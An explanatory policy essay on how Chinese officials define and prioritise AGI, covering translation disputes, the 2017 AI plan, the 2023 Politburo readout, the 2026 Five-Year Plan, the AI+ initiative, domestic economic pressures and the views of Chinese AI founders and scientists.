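# How Chinese government thinking about AGI shapes US–China AI competition

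## What does "AGI" mean in Chinese policy, and who decides?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all of them. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build such systems, and American officials and executives often describe the two countries as running a race. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese industrial policy, finds a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, which holds that China would upend the balance of power if it reached AGI first. Chan writes in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that this fear later became a key reason for the US export controls that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. So it matters what the Chinese government understands AGI to be, how soon it expects AGI to arrive and what it wants from the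 technology. Most of the public evidence is in official Chinese texts, and analysts disagree about how to translate their central term.

Definitions vary in English too, and even within one company. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, said in early 2025 that AGI would be able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. That autumn, in a speech that Chan quotes, Wu described AGI as a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities" and superintelligence as one that surpasses people and keeps improving itself. American talk of a race leans heavily on the self-improvement. A system that can do most office work would make a country richer, whereas a system that can design its own successor might give a country a lead that no rival could close. (Superintelligence in this sense is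 also distinct from "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name since 2026 for AI in general.)

### One term, two translations

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), where *rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence. *Tongyong* is an ordinary adjective for things in common or all-round use, and Chinese officials also apply it to chips and software. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators have rendered the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. A general-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, as ChatGPT could in 2023. AGI in the usual English sense can do nearly every kind of task as well as a person can. Promoting AGI in that sense may be much more ambitious than promoting general-purpose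 AI, which is industrial policy.

The case for reading the phrase as AGI starts with its history. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They told Mercy Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as "AGI". Their team has read thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. For example, *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Miao, Wang and colleagues in a Chinese journal, puts the English words and the acronym in brackets after the Chinese term. Hannas and Chang conclude that both countries are talking about the same end goal.

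This is good evidence about how scientists write, but weaker evidence about Party and government drafters, who seldom add the English gloss and who write for provincial officials as much as for researchers. CSET itself does not always follow the rule. In a note to one translation, its translators acknowledged that both renderings were possible and chose "general purpose AI".

Chinese scholars have noticed the same ambiguity. Yan Hongxiu's essay *论通用人工智能之“通”* distinguishes two senses of "general" in "general AI". In one, general AI differs from specialized AI because it is not confined to a particular field. In the other, it resembles human intelligence. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, Liu Yongmou complains that technical writers have no consistent definition or yardstick for general AI, and urges policymakers to weigh the competing accounts carefully.

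### The 2017 plan

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, entered national policy in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划). The plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It uses the term only once, in a box that lists basic theories for research, and not in its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Under "big data intelligence", the first of the box's eight headings, the last of five topics is "mathematical models and theories of data-driven general AI" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论).

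Translators disagree even about this phrase. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy, has "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which few English readers would connect with AGI. Chan translates the term as "AGI" but stresses that the plan mentions it only once, in passing. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson (2025) takes the same words as a sign that the Party's idea of frontier technology has included AGI from the start. One research topic out of dozens is weak evidence for that claim. The plan's passage on combining people and machines is better evidence of high ambition. In it, the State Council called for hybrid systems whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed human intelligence. The drafters did not use *tongyong* for that aim, so a search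 for the term misses it.

### The Politburo's sentence and the newspaper's gloss

The top leadership first used the term in public in late April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It appeared in the readout of a quarterly meeting on the economy held by the Politburo, the body of about two dozen top Communist Party leaders that Xi Jinping heads. A readout is the official summary of such a meeting and often the only record of it. This one had a single sentence on AGI, which says, in Heide's translation, that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence" and also calls for an innovation ecosystem and attention to preventing risks. The Chinese text uses the same verb, *zhongshi* (重视), for attaching importance to development and for paying attention to risks. Jiang and Feng, in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control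 risks*, reported it as the first mention of AGI in a Politburo statement.

The Politburo readout does not define AGI. In China's political system, that task falls to the Party and state press. *Economic Daily*, as quoted by Heide, defined AGI as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, explained it at greater length in an article titled "重视通用人工智能发展" ("Attach importance to the development of AGI"), which repeats the Politburo's verb.

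*People's Daily* distinguished specialized AI, which uses a particular set of algorithms and can complete only specific tasks, from general AI, which can generalize from one case to others much as a person does. The article also calls general AI "strong AI". In its example, a general system combines text, images and speech. When given a new task, the system quickly recalls related things it has done, draws on the relevant knowledge and solves the problem creatively.

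ChinaTalk and Chan both take the article as support for the modest translation. In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI, and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case. The Skeptic argues that the newspaper distinguished narrow systems from systems that can do several things, did not mention machines that outthink people, and placed general AI in its "early stages". Chan also cites local plans. Beijing's city government put the term in the title of a 2023 policy, but its measures (computing power, data, foundation models, applications) hardly differ from those officials prescribe for any kind of AI.

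The Believer replies that everyone in the field was talking about human-level AI in the spring of 2023, so leaders who put this term into a major readout must surely have discussed the idea. The *People's Daily* article supports the Believer more than the Skeptic allows. It uses "strong AI", a common synonym for human-level AI, and takes human reasoning as its standard of comparison. In Yan's terms, the article uses both senses of "general" within a few lines, first the contrast with specialized systems and then the likeness to people.

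The modest reading fits the passage somewhat better. The example describes roughly what companies were already claiming for models that combine text, images and speech. Teachers use the Chinese idiom behind "generalize", *juyi fansan*, to describe a quick pupil who infers three things from one, and it implies no superhuman ability. "Early stages" also suggests a technology that already exists in rough form and will improve by degrees, whereas American writers tend to picture a threshold that somebody crosses first. *People's Daily* also took a practical view of AI's uses. Its commentary of 26 June 2023, the second on AI in two weeks, named office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology as fields that could benefit, The Star reported in *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023). The risks it listed were online fraud and threats to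 intellectual property and personal privacy.

The wording does show that the 2017 plan did not make AGI a national goal, and that by April 2023 the leadership had noticed general models and wanted China to develop them. Heide sees this as a clear shift towards the approach of Western companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and that reading holds under either translation. But the wording can't show whether Xi or his colleagues think human-level AI is near, or what they would give up to get it first, because a leader could use the grander term to mean chatbots, or the plainer one while privately hoping for much more. The term is still ambiguous. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has a clause on exploring paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which a forum post promptly announced in English under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

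### Who decides

Authority over AI runs from the Party to the state, and then to ministries, provinces and cities. At the top are Xi and the Politburo, whose members come from the Party, the government and the military. Besides its regular meetings, the Politburo holds "collective study sessions", where an outside expert lectures and the leaders discuss the topic. The choice of topic can signal what the leadership considers important, CSIS notes in its introduction to *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. The April 2025 session was the first on AI since 2018, according to CSET's introduction to its translation of the readout (2025). Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xi then spoke about chips, basic software, applications and regulation but, as Chan points out, did not mention AGI.

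A newer body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, ranks between the leadership and the ministries. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads it, according to ChinaTalk.

The State Council turns the leadership's priorities into directives. It issued the 2017 plan and, in August 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which promotes AI use in almost every industry and part of society up to 2035. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* calls the 2025 document the most comprehensive blueprint so far for how China means to develop and deploy AI.

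Several bodies then carry the directives out, with different jobs and sometimes different instincts:

- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds and organizes research. The 2017 plan placed its implementation office there.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with manufacturers, telecoms and the software industry, and runs funding calls of its own.
- The National Development and Reform Commission is the state's economic planning agency.
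- The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and licenses public AI services. Baidu showed a first version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then, ChinaTalk recounts, waited months for the agency to finish its rules and grant a licence.
- Provincial and city governments offer subsidies, computing power and data to companies on their territory.

These bodies can have conflicting priorities. In the same month that the Politburo called for developing general AI, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules requiring a security assessment before any generative AI product reached the public.

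Companies have no formal place in this order, but the 2017 plan, under the heading "market-dominant", gives them the main role in selecting technical routes and setting product standards. It reserves planning, policy support, safety and regulation for the state. Johnson describes a similar division in 2025, in which officials set standards for evaluation, safety and ethics while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products at scale. So the founders and funders of a Chinese laboratory are the first to decide whether it aims at AGI, within limits that the state can tighten.

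### How a phrase travels

The April 2023 sentence shows how a few words from top leaders become policy. Within weeks, Beijing's city government published a set of measures on general AI and an industry partnership plan, which Heide summarizes. The city would pool and subsidize computing power through a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, start a data partnership with nine initial members, and support research on algorithms, including alternatives to the dominant methods. Regulators would assess any model with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning it could sway public opinion on a large scale. The city also encouraged work on aligning models with human intent.

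Beijing's officials wrote their measures before *People's Daily* explained the term in June, so they had to decide for themselves what it covered, and they applied it to support for large models. That summer, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, suggested at an AI conference in Beijing that ChatGPT would bring about a new industrial revolution, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

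ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the industry ministry made "AGI" one of several focus areas in a funding round, alongside the Metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs (the chips that train AI models) by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Anhui and Guangdong also announced initiatives. The Guangdong Provincial Government's *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024) aims mainly to raise the province's computing power by 50% between 2025 and 2027. ChinaTalk's Believer sees a real turn towards AGI in the local roadmaps, some of which go beyond language models to brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning. The Skeptic replies that the details are about health care, government services, urban management and self-driving cars.

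The 2017 plan had spread similarly. The industry ministry wrote a three-year action plan to implement it (translated by DigiChina), and the education ministry wrote one for universities. Every lower-level office has a reason to repeat the leadership's latest phrase, so the number of documents containing the term reflects obedience at least as much as conviction. When the Politburo held its AI session in April 2025, even the Zhejiang Department of Transport reposted the readout.

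### What counts as strong evidence

The Party itself does not treat all these texts alike. In the study guide that the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) sent to its Party branches that May, the readout of the April session is required reading. An article on AI by Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist who once briefed Xi on the subject, is optional. For judging what the government intends, a reasonable ranking runs from the acts that commit officials most to the words that commit them least:

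1. Decisions and budgets. These cost something, and the size and use of the money matter more than the label on it. They can still leave the purpose open, since a large fund for chipmaking could serve the economy or the military as well as AGI.
2. Plans and directives from the State Council and the ministries. They assign tasks, often with dates, though a long plan has room for nearly every topic.
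3. Politburo readouts. They carry more political authority than any plan but run to a few sentences and leave out the discussion behind them.
4. Signed commentary in the Party press. It shows which arguments editors will print. The author may also be pleading for a field or an institution: Gao, who has written in *People's Daily* that AI is passing from "weak" to "strong", heads a large state laboratory.
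5. Remarks at conferences and in interviews. They are often the frankest statements about AGI, and they bind nobody but the speaker.

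## What do China's leaders want from AI, and which domestic pressures shape that?

According to Kyle Chan, China's leaders see AI much as economists see general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which raise productivity in most parts of the economy and keep improving for decades. The gains from such technologies tend to come late, because factories and offices first have to reorganize their work around them. In April, Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to "turbocharge a wide range of sectors and services", and that AGI is not their goal (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). In a podcast two months later, he compared Beijing's approach to AI with its earlier approach to computers and the internet, and called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" (Hass, Chan and Edelman 2026, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*).

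Xi Jinping described what he wants from AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The official headline on his remarks listed self-reliance, an orientation towards applications, and "healthy and orderly" development. Xi conceded that China was still weak in basic theory and core technologies. He also named China's strengths, including plentiful data, a complete range of industries and many settings in which to apply AI. The State Council's AI+ directive of that August and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 repeated those three strengths almost word for word. Plentiful data helps a country both build and use models, while the other two strengths mainly help a country that intends to spread AI widely.

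The AI+ initiative turns this into targets. Its name echoes "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme that promoted online business in traditional industries. The State Council named six areas for AI+: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The goal is for adoption of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The wording of the adoption targets leaves open what officials will count. A person with an AI-enabled phone might qualify, and so might a factory that has rebuilt its production line, though the factory matters far more for productivity.

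Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics warns against overstating the contrast with Washington. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the Five-Year Plan, he counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also finds the language of strategic competition in both countries' plans, including military metaphors in the Chinese one. David Edelman, a former White House official, went further on the podcast with Hass and colleagues. He thinks American politicians use the idea of a race largely to justify policies they already favour, and that the idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China". So Chinese leaders do see themselves as competing, and in the Five-Year Plan the prize for AI+ is the "commanding heights" of industrial application.

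### AGI in the Five-Year Plan

The plan runs from 2026 to 2030, and its one clause on *tongyong rengong zhineng* comes in Part IV, on "Digital China". The second section of chapter 12 deals with models and algorithms. In the official gazette's text, the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), the sentence is:

鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径。

The drafters encourage innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and swarm intelligence. They then call for exploring ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

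Translators disagree again. Johanna Costigan, a co-editor of the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI", while *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report on the draft by the state news agency Xinhua, has "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The next sentence of the Chinese text also supports Xinhua's version. In it, the drafters use *tongyong* again for the general-purpose large models that they want companies to develop alongside models for particular industries. Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, so nobody needs to explore a path to them. "AGI" is probably the better translation here, unlike in the Politburo readout of 2023.

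But the clause commits the government to very little. It has no budget, deadline, numerical target or responsible agency, although the plan gives numbers elsewhere, such as 500,000 advanced 5G base stations and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power. The clause's verb, *tansuo* (探索, "explore"), is also weak. The plan uses the same verb for a trial of spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren, but calls for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other technologies.

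The tasks nearest to AGI are in other parts of the plan. In a box on frontier science, the AI entry covers chips, software, new model architectures, explainable algorithms and safety technology, but not AGI. The brain science entry in the same box ends with a task to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (类脑通用智能系统). "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore", and this task is better evidence of interest in human-like machine intelligence than the clause that drew attention abroad. The plan doesn't give a funding figure for this task either. It also proposes studying the case for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, the kind needed to train a frontier model. Funding is easier to identify for work further from AGI. Chan told the House committee that embodied AI is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

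Chan's February 2026 essay found that Beijing's national documents hardly mention AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan does mention it, which weakens his finding about the documents' wording. *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That overlooks the 2017 plan, which listed AGI as a research topic, or treats that mention as too minor to count. Still, the term has moved from a boxed list of research topics into the main text of the country's most important planning document, and provincial officials will now have to echo it.

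Chan's larger point, that policy is about applying AI, still holds. He repeated it to the House committee a month after the plan's adoption. Costigan adds that the government's annual work report, which the premier delivered at the same session of the legislature, did not mention AGI. She infers that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal that is worth some research but not urgent enough to be among this year's tasks. That seems right, though a short annual report has to omit a good deal, and the government could be secretly providing funding that the plan does not mention.

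### Growth, ageing and jobs

Slow growth is the clearest reason for China's leaders to want AI to spread quickly. Official growth was 5% in 2024, about half the average of the 2000s. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes urban middle and upper classes demoralized by the end of the property boom. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) was unusually frank about the difficulties in its annual report to the legislature. The draft, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), describes external shocks of a kind rarely seen in years, combined with domestic problems that have no painless solution.

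Officials hope AI will replace some of the growth that property used to provide. AI-related industries should exceed 10 trillion yuan under the plan, according to *15th Five-Year Plan*, an explainer in the state newspaper China Daily. That would equal about 7% of China's 2025 GDP, but the comparison is loose because figures for an industry's size often count sales, while GDP counts only value added. AI's effect on productivity in other industries could be larger, but it is harder to forecast and will depend on how many firms change the way they work.

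Ageing also gives China's leaders a reason to deploy AI now rather than wait for a distant breakthrough, since some employers already cannot fill posts. According to the National Bureau of Statistics, 310 million people in China, 22% of the population, were 60 or older at the end of 2024, and the population aged 16 to 59 had shrunk by almost 7 million in a year. In the plan's box on AI+, the National People's Congress endorsed using embodied AI in jobs that are dangerous or for which employers cannot find workers. The plan also covers AI in elderly care and AI-assisted diagnosis in local clinics.

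China can have a shortage of workers and high youth unemployment at the same time. In August 2025, the statistics bureau put urban unemployment among 16-to-24-year-olds who were not students at 18.9%. Many of these job-seekers are graduates who hope for office work, the kind of work language models do best, so a shortage of care workers or welders does not help them much.

Concern about jobs gives officials a reason for caution. The State Council listed new kinds of jobs among the results it expects from AI+. It also told agencies to assess the risks that AI applications pose to employment, and to steer resources towards uses that create work. The Five-Year Plan similarly calls for strengthening AI's "job-creating effect". These instructions carry no penalty, and an official who has to meet a 70% adoption target will probably find the target more pressing. The concern about jobs may therefore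 affect where AI is adopted more than how quickly. Robots that fill dangerous or vacant posts raise output and threaten few people's jobs. Software that replaces junior office staff is harder for Beijing to welcome, because it worries about unrest among educated young people.

### Chips made at home

To become self-reliant, the government accepts slower and more expensive computing in exchange for a supply that no foreign state can cut off. Chan, citing the research firm IDC, reports that domestic suppliers had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of that was Huawei's. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more. The shift partly reflects US export controls, which had taken Nvidia's best products off the market, but Chinese policy has reinforced it.

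In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, describes incentives to buy Chinese products. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price preference for domestic products in government purchasing. Evaluators would treat a domestic bid of 110 million yuan as 88 million, so it would beat a foreign bid of 100 million. Some data centres that install Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's. Huawei makes up for this by linking many of them into large systems, which use more electricity for the same work, and the subsidy offsets the extra power cost.

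Companies have adjusted without waiting for government orders. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, optimized its models for Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because public-sector customers increasingly expect this. Sun thinks it is still unclear whether the state is backing sound technology, and what will happen if it is not.

In the short run, self-reliance conflicts with reaching AGI early. A government that put AGI first would let its laboratories buy the best chips they could get, whereas Beijing has at times discouraged purchases from Nvidia. Over a longer period the two goals are more compatible, since a laboratory that depends on American hardware can lose its supply halfway through a project. We can therefore infer from Beijing's patience with domestic chips that it either does not expect the next year or two to be decisive or is unwilling to bet that they will be.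 This patience is much weaker evidence of what Beijing hopes to have in ten years.

### Competition among local governments

Local governments add their own AI targets to the national ones. Chongqing, a municipality in the southwest, issued a five-year plan for AI on 31 July 2026. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the national goal of more than 90% adoption by 2030 and adds a local goal of a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. Officials elsewhere have the same reasons to want an AI industry, and they can use land, loans and subsidies to attract one.

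This leads to a lot of duplication. Wang and Zhang (2026), writing in an official newspaper, cite the industry ministry's count of more than 140 makers of humanoid robots in 2025, with over 330 products between them. Robot makers told them they were struggling to make each robot behave the same way. In one case, unevenly applied glue in the motors caused faulty movement. The ministry has since issued common standards, which over 120 firms and research institutes helped to write.

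Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet digitalization targets, often without considering the power supply or whether anyone needed the capacity. Many state companies and agencies also run their own machines. A state-backed think tank estimates that China's rate of cloud use is about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. Schaefer describes scattered centres competing for a limited pool of AI chips. This is a nuisance for a company that wants to run a chatbot, but a more serious obstacle to training a frontier model, which needs a very large number of chips in one place, or at least under one operator.

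The central government is trying to regain control. The plan adopted by the National People's Congress calls for "orderly" construction of computing facilities and a national system to direct work to idle machines. Under the plan, the government will also list the incentives that local governments may and may not offer investors. The plan warns against building too far ahead of demand, as Beijing has warned other industries for years, with mixed success. But Beijing doesn't want to stop local rivalry altogether. Provinces and firms also overbuilt in solar power, and Wallace notes that Chinese manufacturers can now make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. The leadership would be very happy to see cheap robots produced in similar abundance.

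### Control of information

The Chinese Communist Party controls what people may read, so an AI system that answers any question is a political risk to it. The government responded early with interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They forbid output that incites people to subvert state power and require content to reflect "core socialist values". Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. In the Five-Year Plan, the government keeps this system and promises to improve it.

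Licensing delays product launches and makes developers spend effort on filtering. It has less effect on research, because the measures exempt companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could in principle build a far more capable system than anything on sale and need no licence until it offered that system to the public. The demand for political control therefore slows the adoption of AI, which the government wants to happen quickly, more than it slows work towards AGI.

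Officials have regulated AI fairly lightly. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sees the plan as an example of "trigger-based regulation", in which the authorities let a technology spread and step in once a concrete harm appears. She argues in the DigiChina forum that they have treated generative AI as permissively as they did the early internet industry, and that the later crackdown on internet companies shows the danger for investors. When a technology needs new rules before it can operate, the state can also write them quickly. Zhang writes that robotaxis run in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, though robotaxis do not raise the concerns about political speech that chatbots do.

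People often talk to companion chatbots for hours about private matters. Rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. As the date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. Four months earlier, the Five-Year Plan had listed "companionship" applications among the products to develop to raise consumer spending. The two decisions are compatible if the leadership wants the market to grow and also wants regulators to be able to block any product that worries them. But a product that one agency promotes can cause a company compliance problems with another within months.

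The leadership's wish for control also creates demand for AI. The governance section of the plan's AI+ box gives AI a role in public security and in policing the internet, so police and censors are among the intended customers.

### Which of these goals need AGI?

Most of what China's leaders want from AI does not require AGI. Higher productivity depends on how many firms use AI well, and current systems could still spread much further. AGI would raise the possible gains, perhaps enormously, but a hospital or a machine-tool factory would still have to install it, trust it and change its routines. Edelman made this point on the podcast with Hass and colleagues, saying that power lies in diffusion and asking what good a brilliant system is if it stays in a laboratory. Caring for the old and working in dangerous places also require cheap, reliable robots, which a system that matches people only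 at cognitive tasks does not provide.

AGI could make two other goals harder to reach. A system able to do nearly all office work as well as a person would threaten the jobs that unemployed graduates are looking for. Regulators who find it hard to vet a chatbot would also find it harder to vet a system that knows more and acts more on its own initiative. Officials worry separately that AI could escape human control altogether. Self-reliance in chips depends on better lithography machines and higher factory yields rather than on AGI or wide adoption of AI, although large domestic sales of AI help to pay for these improvements.

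The exception is science, the first of the six areas of AI+. The State Council calls for faster major discoveries "from 0 to 1", meaning original breakthroughs rather than improvements on other people's. Narrow AI tools already help with some of this work, such as the search for new drugs. A system that could choose and solve its own research problems would do far more, including in weapons and chip design, and a country could benefit even if only a few laboratories used it. If China's leaders saw convincing evidence that such a system was close, they could give AGI a much higher priority without changing their stated goals for AI.

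## Who in China believes AGI is coming, and does the state listen to them?

If an AI system able to do its own research were close, China's leaders would probably hear about it from the founders of AI companies or from scientists at state-backed institutes. People in both groups say AGI is their goal, but they disagree about what the term means and how to build it, and hardly any will say when they expect it.

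### The founders

Liang Wenfeng, who built DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, talked about AGI well before the company became famous. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview about the fund's move into large models, he called AGI probably one of the hardest things his team could do next. His fullest account comes from a four-hour meeting with investors in 2026, when DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time. A transcript leaked in July. Liang has not confirmed it, but state-owned Yicai reported his remarks from a transcript, according to *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Fortune (2026) also cites a Bloomberg report that he promised investors to keep pursuing AGI, so his aim is well attested, though the details of his remarks are less certain.

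Liang describes progress as a staircase, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript. The 2025 step was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and the 2026 step is agents, which carry out whole tasks. Next he wants continual learning, in which a model keeps learning over long periods as a person does. He thinks such a model could do everything people can do, including developing its own successor. He calls this a singularity but expects the change to be long and gradual, with robots as the last step.

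In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a selection in English, Liang sees no ceiling yet to the gains from scaling up language models, but admits that nobody has found a working method for continual learning. He wants each model to be useful to DeepSeek before anyone else, because he thinks a model that speeds up the company's own research is the fastest route to AGI. He gives no year for any of this. He thinks Chinese models might become adequate substitutes for foreign ones in 2026, but says this would not be AGI.

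Eddie Wu of Alibaba went further in public, in a speech in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports that he described a path from general intelligence to systems that act on their own, and then to superintelligent systems that improve themselves. He said AGI should free people from 80% of routine work, while superintelligence would create "super scientists" and "super engineers" (summarized in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*). In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), the newsletter writer afraw called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence.

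It is hard to tell when Wu expects AGI because his definition of it changes. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that by November he was telling a conference in Wuzhen that AGI was already a reality. That is hard to reconcile with the system he had described early that year, which would have more than 80% of human capabilities. Wu also sells computing power. In the September speech he predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world market, and he promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) Alibaba had already planned for three years of AI infrastructure. The promised spending shows that he expects demand for AI to soar, but it is weaker evidence that he expects superintelligence, since ordinary cloud customers could fill the same data centres.

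In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhipu chief executive Zhang Peng describes a more modest standard. On this view, which he says is a common one, AI becomes AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. He thinks AGI is very likely achievable on a sensible definition, and that the open question is how long it will take.

MiniMax uses yet another test for AGI. Its vice president, Xue (2026), told the Shanghai Forum that the company has always defined AGI as an agent that passes a generalized Turing test, covering images and sound as well as text. He lists five levels: chat, reasoning, agents, innovation and running a complex organization. He said models are close to the third level in programming and already help develop their successors. He expects them to reach top professional standard in much online office work within a year or two, which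 is the closest any of these companies comes to giving a date. But he said MiniMax's mission is not to build a superintelligent system.

ChinaTalk reports that Yang Zhilin, who heads Moonshot, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", which is a statement of priorities rather than a forecast.

### Conviction and marketing

Not everyone in the industry believes this talk. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to reach it. ChinaTalk quoted him in early 2025, and newer models may have changed his view since. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu Xiaohu was calling believers in AGI delusional in early 2024, but a year later he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it too.

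afraw's *Topology of "China AI"* cites an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, identified only as H, who could name perhaps one Chinese founder truly committed to AGI, DeepSeek's Liang. H traces Liang's belief to the idea that the brain uses little energy because only a small part of it is active at a time, so an efficient AGI should also be "sparse". DeepSeek's models work this way, using only some of their parameters for each piece of text. H agreed with his interviewer that other founders use the term AGI because it brings prestige and subsidies. He is a single anonymous source, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also finds Liang unusual among China's technology elite.

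Chinese hobbyists use the term "AGI" even more loosely. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines "Way to AGI", an online guide with more than two million visitors. The site's editors recommend 129 foreign sources, and Qian counts three that are explicitly about AGI. Much of the rest of the site teaches people to build and sell simple chatbots.

What people give up is a better guide to belief than what they call their product. By this measure Liang stands out, since he reportedly put up 40% of a 50 billion yuan funding round himself and told investors that consumer and business products were by-products of the work on AGI. (He also described a fallback. If progress stopped, DeepSeek could live on selling access to its models.)

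Liang's priorities are unusual among Chinese researchers too. He thinks AGI depends on continual learning, but a speaker at a January 2026 meeting of leading Chinese developers said that few people in China want to explore continual learning or long-term memory, because no one knows whether it can be done. According to the speaker, whose remarks are translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, they prefer safer problems, and Chinese teams can master a method within months once somebody has proved that it works.

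### The case against language models alone

Many of China's senior scientists take AGI seriously but doubt that large language models, AI companies' main method, will produce it. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, CSET, 2025) collects their objections. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in vast amounts of text, so it learns how words go together without direct contact with the things they describe. It also keeps no separate store of facts. When it fills a gap between things it has read, the result can be fluent but false, and the model has no reliable way to detect the error. Adding lasting knowledge means more training, which can overwrite what the model already learned (researchers call this catastrophic forgetting). The critics think larger models will still have these faults, because they come from the way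 the models learn.

The scientists propose several remedies:

- **Embodied AI** learns by acting in a real or simulated world. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argues that human-level AI needs this, although he builds language models himself.
- **Brain-inspired AI** copies more of the brain's structure. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences works on networks whose artificial neurons fire in timed pulses, as biological ones do.
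- **Causal and knowledge-based methods** give a system an explicit account of how the world works. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, wants to combine language models with physical principles and structured databases of facts.

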